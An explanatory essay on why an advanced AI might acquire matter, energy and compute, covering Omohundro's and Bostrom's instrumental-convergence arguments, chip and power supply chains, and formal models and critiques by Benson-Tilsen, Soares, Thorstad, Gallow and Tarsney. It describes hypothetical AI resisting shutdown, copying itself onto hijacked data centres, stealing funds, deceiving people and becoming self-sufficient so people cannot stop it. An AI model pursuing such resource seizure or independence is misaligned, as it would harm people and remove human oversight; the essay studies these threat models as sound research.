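# Matter, energy and compute, rather than money, as what an AI would acquire

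## What is the difference between taking wealth and taking matter, energy or compute?

People who write about the risks of advanced AI have long worried that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, since resources help with almost any goal. Most of these resources are physical: matter, energy and compute (the capacity to carry out calculations, which comes from chips and the power that runs them). People who seize things have more often gone after money, goods, or land with tenants on it, and much of what economists and historians have written about robbery and conquest is about taking those things.

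Suppose a thief empties a bank account into another one. The money still buys as much as it did before, and the bank can return it if the police are quick. The thief still depends on other people, because the money is useless until someone accepts it for something like a car or a month's lodging. Now suppose that an agent, meaning anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, covers a valley with solar panels and servers. The panels turn sunlight into power for the chips, so the agent can run computations without trading with anyone. A farmer who used to graze sheep there may win a court case and still not get the pasture back for years, because it lies under concrete.

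### Stored wealth and direct inputs

A thief who takes wealth takes money, securities and treasure, which are valuable mainly because other people will give something for them. A banknote buys a loaf because the baker accepts it, and the baker accepts it because the miller and the landlord will. A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes, and it is worth something as long as the bank pays out and shops accept its transfers. Shares and bonds are claims on what a company's staff will produce, or on what a state's taxpayers will pay, in years to come. Money is in this sense a claim on what other people will do, and it is worth nothing if those people die, stop working or refuse to trade.

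Solar panels and servers give an AI matter, energy and compute that it can use to build or run more of itself without anyone accepting them in exchange. Electricity from the panels would still run the servers if all trade stopped.

Whether something counts as wealth or as a direct input depends partly on who holds it. A warehouse of AI chips is close to stored wealth for a speculator waiting for the price to rise, but a direct input for an AI that can run them. Gold has some use in electronics, but people keep most of the bars in vaults because they can sell them.

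Taking wealth and taking direct inputs also differ in what happens to the thing taken. A transfer changes who owns a thing but leaves the thing as it was. Conversion physically uses a thing up or remakes it, so that nobody can go on using it as before. Stored wealth is nearly always transferred, since a thief would gain nothing by burning stolen banknotes. Direct inputs can also change hands intact, as when a hijacker takes control of a data centre, but they are valuable because they can be used, and using them tends to convert them, as when gas is burned or ore is made into steel. Compute falls somewhere between. An intruder who runs programs on another company's chips for a month leaves the chips more or less as they were, but the owner can't recover that month of computing. Conversion can also hurt people who never owned the thing, such as those in a village downstream of the valley.

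### Why an AI would go after direct inputs

The standard argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described several drives that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a shorter version of the argument in a March 2008 lecture, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

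The argument defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. For almost any goal, the system can do better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Unless the goal gives weight to other people, this reasoning leaves out the harm to whoever had the resources before. Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. He said that without careful design it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources, all to play more and better chess. He spoke of what such systems "will want", but the argument doesn't require them to have feelings, only to make choices that tend towards getting those things.

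Omohundro did not include money in the list of basic resources he gave in Memphis. The omission makes sense, since a chess robot could use money only to obtain something that is on the list. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on his website Self-Aware Systems, also describes the drive towards efficiency in physical terms, predicting that autonomous systems will aim to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards their goals. By that standard, land left as pasture is an unused resource unless the pasture serves the agent's goals.

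The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is the claim that agents with different final goals would seek many of the same means, because certain things raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

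Bostrom lists resources among his convergent means, and argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly every task) could have reason to acquire far more than the computers needed to run its own mind. Humans gather far more than they need to live, partly for comfort but largely to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Even without these social motives, a superintelligence with mature technology could use matter and free energy for almost any goal. More compute would let it think faster or for longer, and more matter would supply backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than a planet.

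Wealth gathered for status is useful only while other people are around to be impressed or paid, whereas an agent calculating digits of pi can use more chips to calculate more digits even if no one else is there.

Bostrom qualified the argument by noting that a resource's value depends on what its holder can do with it, and so on the available technology. Agents that cannot turn generic matter into useful machinery may find gathering more of it a waste of effort. Sand contains silicon, for example, but it is a direct input only for an agent that also has something like a chip industry. He added that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understood. The argument as a whole is about what a goal-directed agent would have reason to do, and it does not establish that the AI systems people build are such agents. Omohundro himself, in defining the tendency, allowed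 that designers might counteract it. Some formal work now addresses whether the acquisition would ever stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American writers on AI risk, argue that an AI indifferent to the physical world would still need matter and energy for processors and for cooling them. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution gave people no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but people dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. This seems right as a reply to the objection that software has little use for land, since software runs on hardware that takes up space.

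### "Made out of atoms"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) wrote the best-known statement of the argument in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." People often quote it with a word or two changed.

The surrounding passage covers a narrower case than later uses of the sentence suggest. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles objects atom by atom, and could therefore rearrange the matter of the solar system. He wrote that such an AI need not bother with robot armies, blackmail or "subtle economic coercion". Those methods work through people's fear or their need for money, and an AI that can rebuild matter directly doesn't have to rely on either. An AI without that machinery is in a different position, and the sentence alone is no guide to what it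 would do.

In a mailing-list exchange of March 1999, Billy Brown (1999) doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. Brown answered that a few cubic metres of matter would make a good enough computer, and that a mind running a trillion times faster than a human one would not wait days for a larger computer to be built. (At that rate, a single day would seem like well over two billion years.) He thought it would sooner move to somewhere with more exotic physics, such as the surface of a neutron star. His objection has some force if the AI has to wait idly during construction, but less if it can set machinery going and do other things in the meantime.

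Later versions put the point in economic terms. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes one in which Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser, an AI that values only the number of paperclips. The AI need not hate anyone, but leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made from the same atoms. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post that starts from Yudkowsky's sentence, adds that the biosphere also holds a great deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom remarked that human beings might be threats to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

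### How a thing is got, and what is got

An AI might buy matter and energy or take them without paying. The classic terms for this choice come from the German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer. In *The State* (1908), he distinguished two means by which people satisfy their needs. The economic means is one's own labour and its fair exchange for the labour of others. The political means is "the unrequited appropriation of the labor of others", or robbery, and he counted conquest and the early state as robbery on an organised scale. He insisted that both serve the same purpose, which is to get things to consume, so the same sack of grain could be bought at market or carried off in a raid. His terms therefore classify how someone gets a thing, whatever the thing is.

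Oppenheimer's terms fit matter, energy and compute a little awkwardly. His "political means" is the robbery of what somebody has already produced, and he thought raiding was pointless where there was nothing of that sort to take. Farmers with hand tools and plenty of spare land had no reason to attack one another, he argued, because their neighbours owned only what they owned themselves, extra land was useless without extra people to work it, and stolen grain would rot. He repeats a report that farmers in Central Africa had to brew their surplus into beer quickly or lose it. But nobody's labour produced sunlight or ore, so the political means has to be defined more broadly, as any taking without consent or payment. The farmers' reason for leaving land alone also doesn't apply to an agent whose machines do the work, since it could use another valley to produce more power and chips.

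Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Stored wealth | Direct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Buying** | An AI earns fees for writing software and puts them into government bonds. | An AI spends its fees on chips and on a contract for a power station's output. |
| **Seizing** | An AI steals passwords and drains bank accounts. | An AI breaks into a data centre and runs copies of itself on the chips. |

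Law and ordinary morality are mainly concerned with how an AI acquires something, so an AI that drains accounts is a thief and one that buys chips is a customer. The physical consequences depend more on what it acquires, because a valley ends up under the same concrete whether the AI bought it at a fair price or stole it. An AI may also switch from buying to taking. In a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* summarises, agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than force would.

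Whether an AI takes wealth or physical resources may affect who is harmed and how a conflict between AI and people would begin. If it does not, existing thought about robbery also applies to taking matter, energy or compute, and some of that thought is reassuring. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses an acquisitive superintelligence that can trade with people or steal from them. It would be taking human output, goods and services that exist only if people keep producing them, so a patient superintelligence has reason to leave people enough to stay productive. The paper allows that a self-sufficient AI, which needs no human inputs, would behave differently. It would have little reason to steal, but might still do people great harm as a side effect of its other activities.

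Oppenheimer's history gives a human case where the taker's needs decided what happened to the victim. He wrote that hunters either killed their war captives or adopted them into the tribe, because they had no use for slaves, while herdsmen kept captives alive to tend their animals. His ethnography is a century old and mostly second-hand, so the pattern may be less tidy than he described. One report he relied on concerned the Scythians, who sacrificed one captive in every hundred.

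## How do matter, energy and compute become more capability, and what is money still needed for?

Sand and sunlight are no use to an AI until something turns them into chips and electricity. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of silage, fermented grass that people don't eat but farmers make in large amounts to feed cattle. Getting from a quartz mine to a running AI takes many more steps than getting from grass to beef, and for now it depends on people throughout.

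### From sand and fuel to operations per second

A chip starts as quartz, from which smelters extract silicon. Manufacturers purify the silicon, grow it into crystals in furnaces and slice the crystals into wafers, thin discs typically 300 mm across. They also polish, clean and inspect each wafer because small flaws can ruin the chips, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A chip factory, or fab, then uses light and chemicals to build circuits on the wafer. The most expensive part of a finished AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that other companies make and the chipmaker attaches at the end, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. Ore is used mostly to make copper for wiring, and steel and aluminium for racks and buildings.

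Power stations supply the electricity by burning fuel, splitting uranium or using wind and sunlight. Inside the chip, the current switches billions of transistors on and off to do arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding short numbers. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so a data centre also needs cooling. Engineers measure compute in operations per second. Halving the number of bits in each number makes it less precise but roughly doubles the speed, and AI systems now commonly work with 8 bits or even 4.

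### What one gigawatt runs

One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that by late November 2026, two AI data centres each had more power than that for their computing hardware alone. They were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic.

OpenAI's slightly smaller site in Abilene, Texas, is a better worked example because it uses only two types of chip, which are fairly similar. Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), puts the site at 824 megawatts across eight buildings. Six of the buildings hold a total of 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and the first two built seem to hold about 50,000 older B200s each. That makes about 400,000 chips in all.

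| | Abilene, November 2026 | Scaled to one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing hardware | 824 MW | 1,000 MW |
| AI chips | about 400,000 | about 490,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 2.0 × 10²¹ | about 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | about $38 billion |

All eight billion people on Earth, each doing one sum per second, would need nearly ten thousand years to do as many sums as that gigawatt powers in one second. The number of chips also fits OpenAI and Nvidia's announced plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres, which would use 4 to 5 million chips according to Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans*.

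A one-gigawatt power station could run roughly 350,000 to 410,000 chips that each draw around 1,000 watts at full load. Servers and networking equipment take a large share of the power, and cooling adds another 20% to 40% at peak, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch also expects about one in five estimates of a site's power to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

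The operations per second are the maximum in the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ. Compute also depends on the type of chip. The New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute.

### What an AI can do with the operations

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Copying the file takes almost no resources, but each running copy takes up chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers one Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, running on all 3.4 million of the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. It distinguishes everyday questions, which have about 8,000 input tokens (short chunks of text) for every 1,000 output tokens, from the work of AI agents, where the input can reach 128,000 tokens. A long task takes more arithmetic than a short one,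 so the same chips could run many more copies doing short tasks than long ones.

An AI can also use compute to think for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra token requires more arithmetic.

The compute can also be used to train a new model. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a size is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A gigawatt of Abilene's chips could perform that many in under two and a half days at peak speed, or in about a week at a third of peak speed. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so there are probably larger runs by now.

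It is harder to estimate how much capability the extra compute adds than how much compute a gigawatt can power. Counting operations misses some of the gain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

### Panels that pay for panels

An AI could use what it gains to get more, and solar panels are the simplest case. A panel's energy payback time is the time it needs to generate as much energy as was used to make it. *Photovoltaics Report*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, puts this at about one year and the lifespan of a solar power system at about 20 years (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). Payback time varies slightly by location, and the previous year's edition gave 1.1 years for northern Europe and 0.9 for the south (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025).

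One panel therefore yields enough energy over its life to make about twenty more. If all the energy from the first panel and every later one goes into making more panels, the number doubles every year. One panel becomes about a thousand after ten years and about a million after twenty, when the first is due to wear out.

That is the best case, because it counts only energy. A panel is about two-thirds glass by weight, with an aluminium frame and a little copper and silver. Someone has to mine these materials, then melt and assemble them in factories that take time to build. The payback calculation also counts one unit of solar electricity as nearly three units of fuel, since an ordinary power station would burn about that much to generate it. This makes no difference for a factory that runs on electricity, but a glassworks that burns gas would need more panels than the payback time suggests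 if it ran on solar power alone. The world's installed solar capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, far short of doubling each year, so something other than energy must have held it back.

Chips have no real equivalent of energy payback, since a chip doesn't make other chips. An AI running on chips might still earn money to buy more of them, or help design better ones.

The stock of compute is growing fast even with people doing nearly all of this work. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth in the total stock has slowed too. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and its latest figure is 2.6 times. The largest individual sites have grown faster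 than the total. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates reflect human companies spending as fast as they can, so they are only a loose guide to what an AI could do with its own factories.

### Where the loop still runs through people

Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One such machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. These firms have to expand together, because output can grow only as fast as the slowest step in production. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the slowest steps in 2025 were memory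 and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

Finished chips then need power. Abilene's first substation could supply 200 megawatts, enough for two of the eight buildings. The one-gigawatt substation for the rest was still unfinished in January 2026, a year and a half after builders started clearing the land. The site also has its own gas turbines. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

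Skilled workers may be harder to replace than equipment. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, and a new design takes them a year or longer. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* treats workers' know-how as a separate requirement from knowledge that can be written down, which a newcomer can license, reverse-engineer or steal. An AI that stole every design file at Nvidia would still lack people who know how to keep a fab running. It might take over design work fairly early, since engineers do that on computers, but servicing a 165-ton machine also takes physical work.

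Chips also wear out. They generally last several years, though experts disagree about how many, and they become outdated before they fail. A March 2025 analysis by Epoch found that, for leading AI chips from Nvidia and others, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. An AI that seized a solar-powered data centre and then lost its suppliers would probably still have working panels long after its chips had failed.

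### Why money is the general-purpose target

As long as people run these industries, an AI that wants much more compute needs their cooperation. It might persuade or deceive some of them, but nearly everyone in the supply chain accepts money, and the AI can spend it on whatever is scarce at the moment. An AI that had only a stolen warehouse of memory chips would be stuck once the shortage moved to electrical transformers. So money, which would be useless to a fully independent machine, is for now the most flexible way to get matter, energy and compute.

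AI companies already work this way. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference with savings, loans or money from investors.

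China shows how much easier it is to buy chips than to rebuild the industry that makes them. American export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so the company relies on a separate manufacturing chain, and its chips made up only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought compute equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of that year, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese buyers turn to smugglers even though their country has so much industry, and an AI with no factories has even more reason to pay someone else for chips.

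A buyer can pay to move up the queue, but can't buy chips that nobody has made yet, and leaders at most of the major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. This demand also affects what households pay for phones and other electronics, because the same companies make memory for those devices and for AI chips. And some people don't want to sell. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, one of the project's sites, and local opposition to another site in Michigan.

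### When an AI could stop paying people

An AI would stop needing people once machines under its control could make and maintain everything it runs on, including replacements for themselves, at least as fast as things wear out. A high level of automation would not be enough. If robots did 99% of the work in a fab but only a few dozen engineers could realign the lithography machines, the AI would still need those engineers to cooperate, and they could ask for a great deal.

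The AI would not have to reproduce all of today's industry. Older chips are easier to make, so an AI that could manage with slower hardware might become independent sooner. With solar panels and a stockpile of spare chips, it might also last several years without suppliers, provided it could finish its own factories before the spares ran out. How soon this could happen depends heavily on robots and factories, not just on progress in software.

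Money would gradually become less important as each newly automated job left the AI with fewer people to pay. Even a self-sufficient AI might still use money, for example to buy a mine from its owner when that would take fewer resources than fighting over it, or to trade with other AIs. But it could keep its chips running without money, and people could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

### The physical ceilings

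Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can support, but today's chips are far below those limits.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Abilene's chips and servers use over a hundred million times that much energy for each 8-bit operation. One operation erases many bits, but even with a thousand erasures per operation, the hardware would use more than a hundred thousand times the minimum. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. At that pace, chips would take over forty years to become a hundred thousand times more efficient.

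Landauer's bound is lower for a colder computer, and it applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle get below it. Nobody has yet built one that can compete with ordinary chips.

In 2000, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer of a given mass. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum rate is 2*E*/πħ, where *E* is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that rate, the computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy for computing. Lloyd's one-litre version would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, and no known technology could control it. The limit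 rises in proportion to mass, so even an AI with perfect hardware could compute faster if it had more matter.

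## Would an AI go on acquiring these resources without limit?

More matter would always make more computing possible, but an AI would have reason to gather it only if the extra matter helped its goal more than gathering it hindered that goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that the benefit would usually be greater. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states this argument mathematically. Its model is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see what the model leaves out.

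### Regions, actions and a pool of resources

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region, which changes that region's state. The agent also has a pool of resources to allocate among the regions, and some actions require certain resources. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones. Any returned or new resources go into the pool for the next step. The agent can always do nothing, which requires no resources.

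In the model, a resource can be energy, matter, or a technology, which lets the agent convert one resource into another. The model can also represent space travel, by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each possible state of each region. The numbers for all the regions add up to a total, *U*, and the agent follows whichever feasible plan ends with the highest total. It knows in advance what every plan would lead to.

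Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, *h*, meaning it assigns the same number to every state of *h*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of *h* as the region where people live. Some critics of Omohundro had said that an AI with no interest in people would ignore them, and the model tests that idea.

The key concept is a "cheap lunch". This is a plan for one region that returns at least the resources put into it at every step, and at some step produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later pay it back. (Their formal definition is a little stricter than the example. Since each step has to return what went into it, a panel with a payback time of one year counts only if a step lasts at least a year.)

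Theorem 1 is mild. If the agent's best plan leaves enough resources idle to fund a cheap lunch in *h*, then adding the lunch does no harm, so at least one of the agent's best plans includes it. Theorem 2 is stronger. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the rest of the universe without using anything from *h*. Let *b* be a plan for the rest of the universe that runs on the proceeds of a cheap lunch in *h*. If

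*U*(*b*) > *u*

then every optimal plan takes resources from *h*.

In the proof, a plan that takes nothing from *h* scores at most *u* elsewhere, plus the fixed value the agent assigns to *h* whatever happens there. A plan that combines *b* with the cheap lunch scores *U*(*b*) elsewhere, plus the same fixed value. Since *U*(*b*) is greater than *u*, a plan that takes nothing from *h* cannot be the best one.

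Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about *h*, up to a point. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state that *h* could be in. If

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ

the conclusion is the same. Even if the lunch leaves *h* in the worst possible state, the agent loses no more than Δ there and gains more than Δ elsewhere.

Both proofs depend on the regions being separate, meaning that utility adds up region by region and one region affects another only through the pool. Extra resources can then only widen the agent's choice of actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems "will seem trivial" to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

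The theorems also don't establish how much the agent takes. They guarantee at least one action in *h* that produces new resources, and a single windmill would satisfy them.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares add an example in which the agent takes nearly everything. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight.

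Suppose an agent starts with no energy. It gives a weight of 1 to region *g*, where all four bits are 0, and a weight of 0 to region *h*, which also has four bits. If it burns everything in *h*, it gets four units of energy, enough to flip all four 0s in *g* and score 4. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to use *g* as fuel. It burns one 0 to flip another, does the same with the remaining pair, and scores 2. In the terms of Theorem 2, *u* is 2 and *U*(*b*) is 4, so the agent burns *h*.

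Now let the four bits in *h* all be 1s, and give them a weight *w*. Burning them now costs the agent something.

| Bits burned in *h* | 1s in *g* at the end | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.25 | Score if *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent burns the whole region when *w* is below 0.5 and leaves it alone when *w* is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since Δ is 4*w* here and 4 > 2 + 4*w* only when *w* is below 0.5.

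Setting the weight on *h* high enough may not make the agent safe, because the agent values 1s and the people in *h* may want something else, such as the pattern 0101. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that for any weight above zero, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in *h*, because the agent can always burn one spare 0 to flip another. An agent with a high weight would therefore rewrite the pattern that people wanted to keep.

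The example also shows when the agent would stop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, provided there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as bits in that region. If *g* had only a single 0, the agent would burn one bit from *h*, flip the 0 and reach the highest possible score. It would have no use for the other three bits in *h*, though nothing in its goal would stop it from burning them. An agent goes on acquiring resources without limit only if there is always something left to improve, which is an assumption about its goal.

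### What "seizing" means in the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent will tend to "seize" resources, by which they mean only that it takes actions that increase its pool of resources. Their model has no ownership or prices, so digging up unclaimed ore, buying a power station and stealing one would all count as seizing. Their prediction that agents trade only while trade yields more than force just follows from the agent choosing whichever action yields the most. The model doesn't include anyone who could raise a price, go to court or fight back, except as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions.

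The model also fits compute less well than matter and energy. The agent already knows the best plan, so it doesn't need to think and would gain nothing from more chips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which the agent can act only once every hundred turns until it has the right resources, and more often after that. They call such fixes "somewhat ad hoc". They think a drive for computing power may appear only in a model of agents with limited reasoning, which they leave to later work.

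### Does the model tell us much about AI?

The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) he argues that they give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Theorems 1 and 2 describe agents that care nothing about what happens in a region, and it was already obvious that such agents would treat the region badly. As an example, Thorstad says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning.

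Theorem 3 is more interesting because it applies to agents that do care. Thorstad replies that nearly everyone sometimes moves resources to where they will do more good, and often should. The worry would be a transfer so large that people could never recover from it, but he sees nothing in the model to show that an AI would be likely to face such a choice and favour the transfer. This seems right, since a single windmill would satisfy the theorem.

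He also objects that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the agent, presumably from its designers, who could make the weight on the human region large. The agent would then look for efficient ways to move resources into that region. Thorstad calls this "a simple matter", but only setting the weight is easy. Deciding what the weight should multiply is hard, and the people who wanted 0101 would face that problem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are too complicated for an agent to satisfy by accident. Thorstad fairly answers that they assert this without arguing for it in any detail.

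Thorstad also objects that the model's agent is a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but with a goal as crude as counting 1s. He argues that an agent as sophisticated as the argument requires could also understand the reasons against stripping the resources from a region where people live. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since an agent can understand a reason and still not act on it. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but wants an argument that it is likely.

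He lists several repairs that designers might try. In one, the AI estimates the probability, γ, that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiplies the act's utility by γ or γ². An act worth 1,000 with a γ of 0.1 would then count for 100 or 10. A large enough utility would still outweigh a low γ, so his other version, in which the AI ignores any act whose γ falls below a set level, seems more robust. Both rules depend on the AI estimating γ honestly and accurately.

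Thorstad also suggests bounding the utility function, so that success elsewhere can't be worth more than some maximum. In Theorem 3, this helps only if the agent also has some concern for *h*. If the most the agent can gain elsewhere is 10 and Δ is at least 10, the condition can never hold. But if the agent is indifferent to *h*, Δ is zero and any gain satisfies the condition.

A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), describes two ways in which an AI's goals could be bad enough to be catastrophic. The AI might give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that loss. These correspond to the two sides of Theorem 3. The first makes Δ small, and the second makes *U*(*b*) − *u* large. Thorstad doubts that developers would make such large mistakes, because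 language models already understand human morality fairly well. An AI with only slightly mistaken values, such as one that values people drinking green tea a little too much, would not be dangerous in either way.

### Would most goals lead to acquisition?

The Bit Universe agent has a goal that its inventors picked, but the thesis of instrumental convergence is about a wide range of goals. Another way to test the thesis is to draw goals at random and see what they have in common. Gallow does this in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected.

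Gallow first distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Likewise, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources on the way to the shop, because that would delay the milk.

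He then gives each possible outcome a random number for how much the agent desires it. The numbers are independent of one another, and no outcome is favoured in advance. In a one-off decision between any two options, such as taking over a power station or leaving it alone, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more options, some biases appear, including one towards options that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an option's possible values is proportional to √(Σ*p*²), where the *p*s are the probabilities of its outcomes. This square root is 1 for an option with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one that spreads its chances evenly over four outcomes. The certain option is therefore more likely to come out best, and also to come out worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the chances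 of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason why gathering resources should generally leave less to chance, and thinks new technology may well leave more.

The other two biases are towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more options later. For example, an agent might be able to take a prize today or wait for one of four others on later days. If its desires for the five prizes are equally random, today's prize will be its favourite only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait.

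Gallow accepts that acquiring resources and keeping options open may overlap in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again each time it survives. The gamble has more possible choices after it, so an agent with random desires leans towards it, even though it may well die. On his analysis, random desires do not generally favour acquiring resources.

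Gallow reaches a different result from Benson-Tilsen and Soares mainly because he allows for different desires. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, the agent cares only about the final state of the bits. Gallow's agent can also care about what it does along the way. For instance, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take people apart for their atoms. Because Gallow picks the agent's desires at random, they are as likely to count for an act of acquisition as against it, so they cancel out. Engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random, though, and Gallow himself concludes that finding out what future systems will want requires empirical work.

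Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis against both Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a one-in-three chance that an agent with few resources cannot change. With more resources, the agent could make whichever outcome it liked ten percentage points more likely. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another would choose to have the extra resources, and would run a small risk of a bad outcome to get them. Tarsney names money, energy and compute as resources that might work like this.

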